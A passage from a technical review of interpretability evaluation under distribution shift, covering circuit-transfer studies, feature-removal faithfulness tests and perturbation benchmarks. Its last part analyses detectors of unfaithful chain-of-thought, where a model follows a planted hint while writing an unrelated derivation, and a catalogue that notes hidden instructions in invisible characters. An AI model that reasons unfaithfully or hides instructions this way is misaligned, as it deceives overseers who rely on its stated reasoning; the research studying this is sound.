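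Accuracy also depended on the direction of the shift, which the averages don't show. In the 1.4B model, circuits for rarer words were right on 92.1% of prompts with common words, while circuits for common words were right on 71.7% of prompts with rare ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of edges in the circuits for rare words. In their second task, choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a subject, the circuits for rare words were not consistently larger, and the asymmetry mostly disappeared or reversed.

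They then used interchange interventions to compare the bands without relying on circuits. They replaced the model's state at the last word with its state from a prompt in another band, and in the four larger models the output followed the new prompt at least 94% of the time. The difference between swaps within and across bands was at most 0.004. However, these results come from the layer where the intervention worked best, which was late in every model (for example, layer 11 of 12). By then, the state may already contain the word to be copied. The result shows that the model stores the answer in a compatible form across bands, but it is weaker evidence that the model finds the answer in the same way.

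To check that their test could detect separate mechanisms, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small Transformers to copy a word from the prompt after one cue and to recall a memorised pairing after another. In six models, ablating attention in the later layers damaged copying but not recall, and ablating the other components in those layers did the reverse. In these models, circuits for the same cue had an edge similarity of 0.789 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different cues had a similarity of 0.211, and the edges specific to one cue did not help on the other. The procedure can therefore detect separate mechanisms when they are this distinct.

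### What the two papers disagree about

The results do not directly contradict each other, because Rai and colleagues changed the number of people, the position of the answer and the form of the names, while Bayat Makou and colleagues changed how common the words were. A model could copy rare and common words in the same way but handle "Mary" and "Person X" differently. Both papers also accept failed transfer as evidence of separate mechanisms.

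The papers actually disagree about how to interpret edge overlap. Rai and colleagues cite low overlap as further support for several mechanisms, but Bayat Makou and colleagues deny that overlap alone supports this. Some of Rai and colleagues' data favour the second view. Their circuits for adding two numbers and for adding three have a similarity of 0.36 in Llama, lower than the median of 0.45 for the seven pairs that failed both ways. Yet the two circuits are interchangeable, with both scoring 0.93 on sums of two numbers and 0.90 on sums of three.

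The two papers also treat one-way transfer differently. If circuits for rare words in the 1.4B Pythia model score close to the 88% average on their own prompts, circuits from common words, at 71.7%, fall about 16 points short. Rai and colleagues would probably have recorded that as a failure, with partly distinct mechanisms as one possible explanation. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute it to the number of edges in the circuits. That can't explain the asymmetries Rai and colleagues found, because all their circuits contain 5% of the edges, although one circuit may still be a better selection of edges than another.

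Calling two circuits "the same" is also ambiguous unless researchers say whether they are comparing components or edges. Many circuit studies keep every outgoing connection of a component if at least one of them belongs to the circuit. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the common edges of the 1.4B model this way, accuracy rose from about 12% to 97%. A small common core therefore seems to explain the task at the level of components, but it explains little at the level of edges. Nainani and colleagues similarly found that the IOI circuits for GPT-2 had identical components but different edges.

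### Circuits as estimates from a sample

The circuit that researchers find depends on the particular prompts they use. Méloux and colleagues (2025), cited in *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), treat circuit discovery as statistical estimation and found that EAP-IG circuits change markedly when the prompts are paraphrased. On this view, a difference between two circuits is evidence of a shift in mechanism only if it is larger than the difference between two circuits found using the same kind of prompt.

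Rai and colleagues report such a baseline for edges. Circuits from two separate halves of one variant's prompts had a similarity of 0.58, which means they share 73% of their edges if they are the same size. The pairs that failed in both directions had a median similarity of 0.45, or 62% of edges shared. Most of the mismatch is therefore present without any shift, though the baseline may be somewhat too low because each half contains fewer prompts than a full set.

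Their noise baseline for faithfulness is incomplete. They resampled the test prompts but kept the circuit fixed, so the margin leaves out the effect of finding the circuit on a different sample. Bayat Makou and colleagues measured that effect. In the 1.4B model, only 21–27% of edges recurred in all three circuits for a condition, but across all five models, a circuit's accuracy on another sample was 99–102% of its accuracy on its own sample. The missing noise would be small if the same were true of EAP-IG circuits, but this isn't safe to assume because the method, tasks and measure all differ.

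Anani and colleagues try to remove unstable components instead of only measuring them. They delete each example from the dataset with probability p, find a circuit on what remains, and repeat this many times. A component or edge is certified as part of the circuit if it appears in more than a fraction τ of the runs, and certified as outside it if it is absent from more than τ. For everything else, the method makes no decision. The certificate holds for up to

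r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

insertions, deletions or substitutions in the dataset.

With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.9, r is 4. Suppose someone replaces four prompts. A run omits all four with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, and then gives the same circuit before and after the replacement. The replacement can therefore change the outcome in at most about 34% of runs. An edge that appeared in more than 90% of runs still appears in at least about 56%, which is a majority, though this argument alone does not show that it stays above τ. With five replacements, the lower limit would be about 49%, so a majority would no longer be certain.

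Anani and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers and on GPT-2, where the tasks included IOI. The certified language circuits needed up to 80% fewer edges for the same or better accuracy. On shifted image datasets, accuracy improved by up to 56%. Stable circuits thus seem to generalise better, but the certificate does not cover a change of template, which replaces every prompt at once. Voting may also discard edges that matter for only a few prompts, and detecting a mechanism that the model rarely uses would require those edges.

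### Testing whether the mechanism survives

A more convincing transfer test would combine parts of these experiments. Researchers would find several circuits on separate samples from each template and test every circuit on both templates. For each pair of circuits, they could add the two scores on the circuits' own templates and subtract the two scores on the other template. This avoids mistaking a circuit that scores higher on both templates for a change of mechanism. For Llama's two name orders, the result is 0.85 + 0.99 − 0.85 − 1.01 = −0.02, and for names and letters it is 0.90 + 0.92 − 0.78 − 0.79 = 0.25. If the second figure is well above what separate samples from a single template produce, the edges that suffice for names differ from those that suffice for letters.

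Even then, the model might carry out the same steps through different heads. It can also use the same heads for different computations on different templates. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work by Franco and colleagues (2026), who found that a name mover head in the IOI circuit can carry entirely different signals on different templates while keeping its general role. Faithfulness and edge overlap show which connections are enough to produce the answer, but they don't measure what those connections transmit.

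Interchange interventions at an earlier stage, like those of Huang and colleagues on Llama-3, can test more directly whether the model keeps its mechanism across templates. If GPT-2's signal for the repeated name has the same effect when copied from one template to another, both templates use it in the same way, even if the circuit search selected different edges for them. If the effect differs, researchers would have to check that the same swap works between two prompts from a single template before concluding that the templates use the signal differently.

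## Removed words and pixels: shift that the test itself creates

Feature attribution methods score each part of an input, usually a word or token in a text or a pixel in an image, by how much it contributed to the model's output. To test whether the scores are faithful, researchers usually remove the highest-scoring parts and measure how far the model's confidence falls. But an input with parts missing is out-of-distribution (OOD), which in this section means unlike the model's training data or, for a fine-tuned model, its fine-tuning data.

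Suppose a classifier gives "The film was wonderful" a 98% probability of being positive, and an attribution method ranks "wonderful" as the most important word. A researcher replaces that word with a mask token, a special symbol for a missing word, and the probability falls to 55%. It may have fallen because the classifier relied on "wonderful", or because the classifier responds erratically to mask tokens, which its training reviews didn't contain. Masking "film" instead helps to separate the two causes, because "film" expresses no opinion. If the probability then falls to 60%, the mask token itself probably caused most of the original fall. If it falls only to 97%, the loss of "wonderful" is the better explanation.

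*Comprehensiveness* is how far the probability of the original prediction falls when researchers remove the important parts, here 43 points. *Sufficiency* is based on how far it falls when they keep only those parts, and this fall should be small. Testing sufficiency usually means removing much more of the input than testing comprehensiveness does.

### Retraining on damaged images

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) propose a test called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). They rank the pixels in every training and test image with an attribution method and replace a top-ranked share with the average colour. They then train a new classifier from scratch on the altered images. Since the training and test images are altered in the same way, a fall in accuracy should reflect lost information.

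"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" showed the need for retraining by removing pixels at random. A ResNet-50 classifier correctly labeled 76.68% of intact ImageNet images. Its accuracy fell to 0.5% when 90% of the pixels were replaced, but classifiers trained on such images reached 63.53%. The altered images therefore still contained much of the information needed to classify them, though the original classifier could not use it.

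The ROAR paper also tested the worst possible ranking on an artificial dataset with 16 features, of which four were informative. This ranking put the 12 useless features first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made the ranking look good, but with retraining it did not fall until all 12 useless features had been removed. On real images, ROAR found that the three basic attribution methods were no better than a random ranking.

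The main objection to ROAR is that it tests a different model from the one researchers wanted to explain, as Wei, Turbé and Mengaldo (2024) note in *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods*. Suppose a classifier recognises taxis by the sign on the roof. A correct explanation highlights the sign, ROAR removes the sign from every image, and the new classifier learns to use the yellow paint instead. Accuracy hardly falls, so the correct explanation gets a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluate a different model, and they remove increasing shares of the pixels to expose redundant clues like the paint, but accuracy may not fall until all of these clues are gone.

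*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the positions of the missing pixels can also give the new classifier information. For example, if an explanation highlights the whole bird in each photograph, removing those pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports another bias, related to how blurry the attributions are.

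### Five ways to remove a word

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, kept the original model but questioned the usual argument against OOD inputs. They argue that when a single trained model's confidence falls after some features are replaced, the replacement is undoubtedly the cause. Asking what would have happened if the damaged input had been in-distribution means asking about a different model.

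Their own objection is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, but on an input unlike its training data, a model's output depends heavily on accidents such as its random starting weights. They imagine a classifier trained to judge the sentiment of single words. Masking the only word always leaves a lone mask token, which the classifier never saw in training. Suppose the classifier is trained with two different random seeds, and both versions give "awful" a 97% probability of being negative. If one version gives the mask token 90%, the importance of "awful" is 7 points. If the other gives it 20%, the importance is 77 points, although both learned the same thing about "awful".

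Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words. The table shows each one applied to "wonderful" in the earlier sentence. An embedding is the vector that represents a token at the model's input.

| Method | What the classifier receives |
|---|---|
| Attention mask | The full sentence, but no position can attend to "wonderful" |
| Mask token | "The film was" and a mask token |
| Slice out | "The film was" |
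| Zero vector | The full sentence, with zeros as the embedding of "wonderful" |
| Marginalize | Versions with likely words in the gap, whose predictions are combined by likelihood |

The researchers compared how far each removal method moves the input from the training data by removing the same random 20%, 50% or 80% of tokens with every method and measuring the classifier's accuracy. Losing information also lowers accuracy, but because the missing tokens are the same, they attribute differences between methods to how far out of distribution the resulting inputs are. They trained ten copies each of BERT and the similar model RoBERTa on SNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) and SST-2 (the sentiment of film reviews).

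The attention mask and the mask token did best. With BERT on SST-2, zero vectors gave accuracy up to 10.45 points lower than mask tokens. Marginalizing, which should produce the most natural sentences, was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method. This shows a weakness of accuracy as a measure of shift. If the generator fills the gap in "The film was" with "terrible", the sentence is ordinary, but the new word is evidence for the wrong answer.

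The mask token's success may also not carry over to models such as Llama, which learn to predict the next token. BERT and RoBERTa learned to fill in masked words during pretraining, so they had already seen the mask token, even though it is absent from the fine-tuning data.

### Training the model on inputs with holes

Hase and colleagues' main solution was to train the model on inputs with missing tokens before explaining its predictions. In Counterfactual Training, every training batch also includes a copy of each text that keeps only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens, chosen at random, with the original label. If half the reviews reduced to "The film was" are positive, the model does best in training by giving that fragment a 50% probability of being positive. The model therefore learns to treat missing tokens as neutral, rather than relying on its starting weights to make them so.

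This training lowered accuracy on intact texts by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. On damaged texts, it improved accuracy by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between the tested removal methods almost disappeared. Unlike ROAR, the method lets researchers test an explanation of a single prediction by the model they use, provided they train it this way from the start. If they train a second model only to evaluate explanations of the first, the objection to ROAR applies here too.

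Explanations often scored worse on the retrained models. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, Hase and colleagues drew many random explanations for each prediction and kept the best one. Its comprehensiveness was 55.8 points for ordinary models and 31.6 for the retrained ones. They conclude that high scores are easier to get with OOD inputs because it is easier to find removals that push the confidence towards 0 or 1. But some of the gap may reflect a real difference in how the models use their inputs. A model trained on fragments may have learned to use several clues, and would then lose less confidence when one is removed.

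Later work developed the same idea. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) fine-tuned RoBERTa on masked texts without losing performance on any of 16 datasets, and used a separate test to check that masked inputs had become in-distribution. *F-Fidelity* (2024) also added a fine-tuning step to reduce the shift, and applied it to several types of data.

### A random explanation as the baseline

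Researchers who cannot retrain the model can compare an attribution method with random scores. This comparison matters when the texts also come from a new source, as Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) showed in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*. They fine-tuned BERT on one set of reviews, then tested explanations of its predictions on that set and two others. They expected the explanations to be less faithful on the new sources, but sufficiency and comprehensiveness were often higher there.

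The table gives normalized comprehensiveness, where higher is better, for random scores and two attribution methods. DeepLift compares activations with those on a blank input, and scaled attention multiplies attention weights by their gradients.

| Fine-tuned on | Tested on | Random | DeepLift | Scaled attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | Yelp | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Yelp | SST | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
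| Yelp | IMDB | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| Musical instruments | Musical instruments | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| Musical instruments | Pantry goods | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.51 |

When the Yelp model is tested on film reviews, DeepLift's faithfulness scores rise, but the random baseline's scores rise by the same amount, leaving a gap of 0.04 in all three rows. On pantry goods, DeepLift scores worse than random. Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend trusting a method on new domains only if it beats the random baseline, and they treat a larger margin as a sign of greater faithfulness. Scaled attention was the only method that consistently beat the baseline.

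The normalization may explain part of the rise. The score divides the fall in probability by the fall for a blank input, in which every embedding is set to zero. Suppose the model gives its prediction a probability of 0.9 on a familiar review and 0.5 on a blank one. If removing some words lowers the probability by 0.1, the score is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. If the model starts at 0.7 on an unfamiliar review, the same fall gives 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. This effect would raise the score of any explanation, including a random one.

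*Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (2023), however, repeated the comparison on the same six datasets and found higher scores on familiar text, except for models trained on Yelp. The baseline is useful in both cases because researchers do not need to know in advance whether scores will rise or fall.

### Tests in 2025 and 2026

No single test has replaced the older ones, and much recent work still removes features from a fixed model. These studies differ mainly in how they replace the removed features. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) blocks attention to up to 20% of the tokens, which leaves the other tokens in their original positions. *DMDIntel* (2026) substitutes whitespace. *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) sets chosen representations to zero and compares the result with random removal. For images, *What Pixels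 Are Enough?* (2026) uses average colours in one test and noisy interpolation in another.

Tests of generative models also use random baselines. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) reports that its ranking beat random rankings on 91% of targets when tokens were deleted and on 78% when they were inserted.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that even a random baseline can mislead if it removes a different amount of text than the method it is compared with. They studied a "soft" test that keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution score, so methods with higher average scores keep more words. On film reviews with Llama, random scores kept an average of 80 words and DeepLIFT kept 20. Random scores also scored higher on sufficiency, at 0.132 compared with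 0.087 for DeepLIFT.

Huang and Chan correct this by raising every score sᵢ to a power α, chosen so that

(1/m) Σᵢ sᵢ^α = π,

where m is the number of words and π is the share to keep. For example, scores of 0.81 and 0.25 have an average of 0.53. With α = ½ they become 0.9 and 0.5, which gives π = 0.7. After this correction, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency for both Llama and Mistral. On comprehensiveness, they still beat at least two attribution methods for each model. The correction equalises the amount removed but does not make the input natural, since the test still sets embeddings to zero, and Huang and Chan list this as a limitation.

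Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, instead replace the removed pixels with realistic content. If a classifier's first guess is "dog" and its second is "cat", they have an image generator repaint the patches that the explanation ranks as most relevant, using the prompt "cat". The explanation gets credit only if the prediction changes to "cat". It gets more credit if the pixels relevant to "cat" after repainting are in the repainted area or were already relevant to "cat" before. Deleting, blurring or averaging pixels often failed to separate real explanations from random ones, but repainting separated them clearly.

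The older tests also ranked SmoothGrad first for convolutional networks, while the new one ranked GradCAM or FullGrad first. Cohen and colleagues suggest that SmoothGrad benefits from highlighting scattered pixels, because scattered holes disturb a classifier more. If so, a method that beats a random baseline may not have found the important pixels when its holes differ in shape from the baseline's.

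Repainting adds evidence as well as removing it, so a convincing cat may change the prediction even if the pixels it replaced had not mattered. Generated images may also be out of distribution, as Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021) warned about earlier repainting methods in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*.

### Measuring how far the input has moved

Removal tests cause shift as an unwanted side effect, whereas the altered prompts for Llama-3 changed background conditions on purpose. A removal test should take away information and change as little else as possible, while the Llama-3 prompts were meant to keep all the information the task needs. Both designs need a measure of how far the input has shifted. Accuracy is a poor measure for removal tests because it also falls when information is lost.

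Qiu and colleagues measure the distance for each image. They compute h, the similarity between the image's internal representation and the closest class, and define an inlier score

s = (h − h_grey) / (h_original − h_grey),

limited to values between 0 and 1. The intact image scores 1 and a completely grey one scores 0. If h is 0.8 for the original, 0.2 for grey and 0.5 for a damaged version, s is 0.5. They multiply the classifier's confidence by s, so a confidence of 0.9 on the damaged image counts as 0.45. However, h may also fall because the holes cover the object itself, in which case the correction penalises the loss of information that the test is meant to detect.

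Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, use a measure for whole datasets. They compare how often the model predicts each class on damaged inputs, q, and on intact ones, p:

D = Σ_c q_c log(q_c / p_c).

Suppose a classifier labels half of the intact brain scans and 80% of the damaged ones "healthy". Then D = 0.8 log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. D is 0 when the class frequencies have not changed, even if individual predictions have, as when ten scans switch from "healthy" to "tumour" and ten others switch the other way.

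To reduce this bias without retraining the model, Sridhar and colleagues add a small linear layer after its outputs. They train the layer on damaged inputs to reproduce the model's predictions on the intact versions. The method needs only the model's output scores, and it was competitive with retraining in tests that included Llama 3.1 8B on medical questions. However, the explanation then describes the model with the added layer rather than the model alone, which is a milder version of the problem with ROAR.

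One of their examples isolates the effect of the holes more directly. A classifier correctly detected a tumour in an intact scan but labelled the scan healthy when they blacked out irrelevant areas and left the tumour visible, so loss of the tumour cannot explain the error. Researchers can run the same check wherever they know which parts of an input are irrelevant to the correct answer, although the model may have relied on some of those parts anyway.

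## Checking that a perturbation preserves what it should

Sridhar and colleagues blacked out the irrelevant parts of a brain scan, and anyone could see that the tumour was still there. It is harder to tell whether a reworded question still means the same thing, and harder still to tell whether a model answers it in the same way. Many studies simply state that their perturbations preserve the meaning or the task.

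Researchers can check what a perturbation preserves in three ways. They can allow only edits that cannot change the correct answer, such as writing "60 percent" for "60%". They can ask people whether the original and altered texts mean the same thing. They can also intervene on the model, or on the reasoning it writes, and see whether the answer still depends on the same things. The first two checks can establish that the task is the same, but only an intervention gives evidence about the model's computation.

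### Edits that cannot change the answer

In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) built 677 pairs of problems from GSM8K. In 341 pairs they gave the characters random new names, and in 336 they changed how numbers were written, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars". Neither edit changes the quantities, so the correct answer should stay the same. They discarded any pair in which the edit introduced an ambiguity.

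Such edits can still go wrong. If "Tom told Anna that he had lost his ticket" becomes "Maria told Anna that he had lost his ticket", it is no longer clear who lost the ticket. A program that moves dollar signs could turn "$5 million" into "5 dollars million". The filter should catch these cases, but Han and colleagues do not say how many pairs they discarded or how they judged ambiguity. Huang and colleagues gave a threshold for their filter on Llama-3's prompts, but that filter tested the form of the outputs, not the meaning of the prompts.

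Han and colleagues then counted how often a model went from a right answer to a wrong one:

flip(q, q′) = 1 if f(q) = a and f(q′) ≠ a, and 0 otherwise.

Here q is the original problem, q′ the altered one, f the model's answer and a the correct answer. The flip rate is the average over all pairs.

| Model | All pairs | New names | New number formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 45.1% | 27.3% | 63.1% |
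| Llama-3-8B | 33.5% | 23.5% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8% | 18.2% | 39.6% |

The flip rate doesn't count answers that go from wrong to right. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 original problems. After the edit, it fails 20 of those 60 but solves 15 it had failed before. The flip rate is 20%, although accuracy falls by only 5 points. The rate also depends on how many problems the model could solve before the edit, since the 20 flips are a third of the 60 it had solved.

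Accuracy alone can also mislead in the opposite direction, by hiding changes in a model's answers. Tran (2026) reports in *perturber* that swapping easily confused words, such as "their" and "there", left every tested model's accuracy nearly unchanged but changed about fifty of each model's answers. Reporting the original accuracy, the change in accuracy and the number of changed answers would avoid both problems.

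The number formats cause the most flips, which is odd because "5 dollars" seems an even safer edit than a new name. The models may really be this sensitive to how a number is written, or the new format may have changed how they wrote their answers. If a model wrote "18 dollars" where the scoring program expected "18", a correct answer would count as a flip. Reading a sample of the flipped answers would settle this.

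*perturber*, a catalogue and software tool published in October 2026, defines 68 perturbations in 11 families so that two studies of "typos", for example, can apply the same edit. Tran marks a perturbation as in scope if it is a natural change of surface form that preserves meaning and could be produced by a real user. Eight perturbations fail this rule, including some that hide extra instructions in invisible characters.

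Some perturbations that the rule counts as in scope are still open to dispute. One adds a control character that makes the text appear backwards in many programs. Few users would do this by accident, and a person reading the screen would see different text. Another adds an emotional plea before the question, which keeps the question intact but changes the message as a whole. A researcher who filters the catalogue by scope still has to decide whether each perturbation suits the task.

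### Asking whether the meaning survived

Automatic text attacks made human judgement important in this field. These programs search for small edits, often synonym swaps, that make a classifier change its prediction. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) found that the edits made by two leading synonym attacks often changed the meaning of the text, and that 38% introduced grammatical errors. They then surveyed human readers to set stricter limits on how far a substitute word or sentence could differ from the original. With these limits, the edits preserved meaning and grammar better, but the attacks' success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points.

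*Adversarial GLUE* (2021) applied 14 attack methods to a standard set of language tasks and had people check the results. Around 90% of the altered examples either changed the meaning or misled the annotators too. The benchmark includes only examples that passed its filtering.

The search helps to explain these numbers. Suppose a review calls a film "funny", and a program tries up to fifty substitutes until the classifier changes its prediction from positive to negative. "Amusing" will probably fail and "odd" may succeed, because "odd" makes the review less favourable. The program counts this as an error, although the new prediction may be correct. Any researcher who tries many perturbations and keeps those that lower accuracy most runs the same risk, even if each one looks harmless on average.

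Human checks are slow, so some researchers now use a language model instead. Tran had Llama-3.3-70B judge whether the original and altered texts in 313 pairs had the same meaning. The average same-meaning rate for in-scope perturbations was 0.67. Changes to formatting, surface conventions such as quotation marks, and padding each had a rate of 1.00, while edits to words had a rate of 0.74.

Tran also used the model to judge the out-of-scope perturbations, which are supposed to change the content. They scored only 0.15, so the model did not label every pair "same". As a second control, Tran used edit distance, a measure of how many characters differ, because a high score might otherwise only mean that the perturbations had hardly changed the text.

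The check covers only six input texts, and Tran presents it as a demonstration that the method works, not as a validated score for each perturbation. One published example gives reason to doubt the judge, which rated the question "What is the capital of France" and an altered version beginning "Why did the capital of France" the same. People should review at least a sample of a model's ratings, particularly where an edit rewrites whole sentences.

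Haller and colleagues used perplexity and counts of six-token sequences to estimate how unfamiliar a text is to a model, which judgements of meaning do not measure.

### The same meaning by a different route

Reordering the fields of a JSON Schema, one of the perturbations in Tran's catalogue, clearly preserves meaning but probably changes the model's computation. A JSON Schema formally describes the fields that a structured answer must contain. Reordering them doesn't change which answers are permitted, so nobody needs to judge whether the meaning has changed. But systems that force a model to follow a schema often make it write the fields in the order listed. If "answer" now comes before "reasoning", the model has to write its answer before any reasoning.

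Han and colleagues looked for differences inside their models with the logit lens, which treats each intermediate layer as if it were the last and reads off the token it would predict. In Mistral, which has 32 layers, the predictions for the original and altered problems first differed at layer 9.1 on average when the answer flipped, and at layer 11.6 when it did not. So the internal predictions usually diverged even without a flip. However, the problems without a flip include some that Mistral got wrong both times, and a different prediction at an intermediate layer does not necessarily mean that the model used a different method.

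Han and colleagues also tried to repair flipped answers by activation patching, a kind of interchange intervention. They ran the model on the altered problem but replaced its states at the differing tokens with those from the original problem. Patching at one layer or another restored the correct answer in 43 of 60 cases for Llama-3, 3 of 60 for Mistral and none of 60 for Qwen. They conclude that failures pass through a few layers in Llama-3 but are spread widely through the other two models.

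The low figures may simply mean that the tokens did not line up, as can happen when "$5" becomes "5 dollars", or that the procedure replaced too few states. If two prompts have the same number of tokens, replacing the states of all differing tokens at the start of the model nearly recreates the original prompt, which the model answered correctly. Patching there should therefore repair almost every flip, but it repaired none in Qwen. Patching an original problem into itself, and then into a version with a different name that has the same number of tokens, would show whether the procedure works.

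### An audit of reasoning texts

*SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether its perturbations preserve a mechanism. It studies detectors, which are programs that take a model's chain of thought (the reasoning text it writes before its answer), sometimes along with the model's internal states, and classify the text as faithful or unfaithful. The text is faithful if the computation it describes produces the answer. For example, it is unfaithful if the prompt contains the hint "a professor thinks it is C" and the model picks C because of the hint but writes out an unrelated derivation.

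Let φ be 1 for a faithful text and 0 for an unfaithful one. A preserving change leaves φ the same, and an altering change turns it into 1 − φ. Preserving changes include paraphrasing, translating and reordering independent steps. Altering changes include adding a hint that decides the answer and rewriting a text so that it states that a hint was used. A good detector's output should stay the same after a preserving change and reverse after an altering one.

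*SIFT* is more useful for its design than for its numbers, because it is an October 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed and some of its basic facts conflict. Mohammad and colleagues list eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3, but write in an appendix that both models in the study have about 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters. They also promise to release hidden states from GPT-4o and Claude 3, but acknowledge elsewhere that outsiders cannot access the hidden states of such models.

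Their main procedure checks only that the label φ stays the same. To check the mechanism as well, they applied a causal mediation test, which checks whether one thing affects another through a third, to 100 pairs for each of six preserving changes. They replaced the reasoning text with a scrambled version of the same length, ran the model again, and counted the mechanism as preserved if the answer changed. The table also shows how often their own detector, also called SIFT, changed its verdict.

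| Preserving change | Pairs that passed the test | Verdict changed, all pairs | Verdict changed, pairs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps in a new order | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Different hint format | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Paraphrase | 0.94 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Translation | 0.91 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Different reasoning budget | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Different model | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.15 |

The average pass rate is 0.92. With 100 pairs per change, each rate is uncertain by several percentage points, so the order of neighbouring rows is unreliable.

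The test shows that the answer depends on the reasoning text, but not that the model reaches the answer in the same way before and after the change. Suppose the original text adds 36 and 47 by carrying, and the altered text computes 36 + 50 − 3. Scrambling either text could make the model stop answering 83, so the pair could pass even though the method had changed. Conversely, a model might use a hint instead of its reasoning text both before and after a translation. Scrambling the text would then leave the answer unchanged, and the pair would fail even though the mechanism was the same. The last row compares two different models, and scrambling a text cannot show that they compute the answer in the same way.

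One of the preprint's own theorems explains the limitation. If two mechanisms respond identically to every intervention in a given set, no detector that uses only those responses can distinguish them. The audit uses a single intervention and records only whether the answer changes, so many different mechanisms would give the same result.

The 92% pass rate is also surprisingly high. The shares that Mohammad and colleagues report imply that about 57% of the texts were labelled faithful. If answers depended on the text mainly in those cases, only about that share of pairs should have passed. The audited pairs may have been unusually faithful, but a page of scrambled words is also a very unusual input, and it could disrupt a model that had not been relying on its reasoning at all, just as a mask token can disrupt a classifier. Replacing the reasoning with a fluent text about another problem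 would be less disruptive, although that text could distort the model's answers in other ways.

A more specific intervention would come closer to comparing mechanisms. Researchers could change "carry 1" to "carry 0" in both the original and the translated text. If the answer changes from 83 to 73 in both, the model uses the carried digit the same way in both languages. Circuit transfer tests compare the model's internal components more directly, but they don't show what those components compute either.

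### Changes that should make a difference

A detector that labels every text faithful is useless, but it passes every test made up only of preserving changes because its output never changes. Tests also need altering changes as controls to expose such a detector.

Mohammad and colleagues combine the two requirements in one score. Let V be the share of preserving changes after which the verdict changes, A the share of altering changes after which it changes correctly, and κ the share of texts on which the detector gives a verdict at all. The score is

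κ · 2(1 − V)A / ((1 − V) + A).

The constant detector has V = 0 and A = 0, so it scores 0. A detector that reverses its verdict after every edit has V = 1 and also scores 0.

The score cannot exceed κ, because the fraction is at most 1. SIFT gives a verdict on only 49% of texts, yet Mohammad and colleagues report a score of 0.72 for it. With their values V = 0.10 and A = 0.76, the formula gives 0.40. Elsewhere they give A as 0.26, which would lower the score to 0.20. They had only three pairs for each of two altering changes, and they write that the 0.26 comes almost entirely from the third change, cutting the reasoning short. In the preprint, they explain well why the controls matter, but they hardly test whether SIFT passes them.

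The same control would improve tests of language models. A model that has memorised the answer to a GSM8K problem may give that answer whatever the characters are called, and so look robust to new names. Changing a price from $5 to $6 changes the correct answer, so repeating the old one would reveal the memorisation. Han and colleagues' pairs contain no such changes, so a pair without a flip may reflect either sound arithmetic or recall.

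### Random seeds as a baseline

A detector's verdict may also change for reasons unrelated to the perturbation. Mohammad and colleagues trained four copies of each detector, with different random starting weights and a different order of training examples, and measured how often the copies disagreed about the same unaltered text. They conclude that over 80% of the instability across all detectors comes from random seeds and not from distribution shift, but their figures support this for only one of the six detectors.

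| What the detector uses | Total instability | From seeds | From the change | Share from seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions of planted hints | 0.310 | 0.093 | 0.217 | 30% |
| Responses to edited reasoning | 0.280 | 0.084 | 0.196 | 30% |
| Hidden states | 0.250 | 0.075 | 0.175 | 30% |
| Mixed features of each text | 0.270 | 0.081 | 0.189 | 30% |
| Stability of attention | 0.282 | 0.232 | 0.050 | 82% |
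| SIFT | 0.102 | 0.028 | 0.074 | 27% |

For the other five, most of the instability comes from the preserving changes. Four of the shares are exactly 30% at the reported precision, which would rarely happen if they were measured separately. Mohammad and colleagues also write that their final set contained only two detectors, SIFT and the attention-based one, so it is unclear where the other four rows came from.

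Their method of dividing up the instability raises a further problem. Let S mean that two copies disagree about the original text, and T that a single copy changes its verdict after the preserving change. They define total instability as

P(S or T) = P(S) + P(T) − P(S and T),

and report that the last term is almost zero. For the attention detector it is 0.0003. If S and T were independent, it would be 0.232 × 0.050, or about 0.012. It should probably be higher still, because a text near the detector's threshold is likely to change sides for either reason. Besides, T already measures the effect of the change with the seed held fixed, so there is no seed noise in it to subtract.

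When one copy of a model judges the original text and another judges the altered version, seed noise can add to their disagreement. Researchers can account for this by comparing that disagreement with how often the same two copies disagree when both judge the original. If they disagree on 28% of original-altered pairs and 23% of originals, the perturbation adds about 5 percentage points of disagreement.

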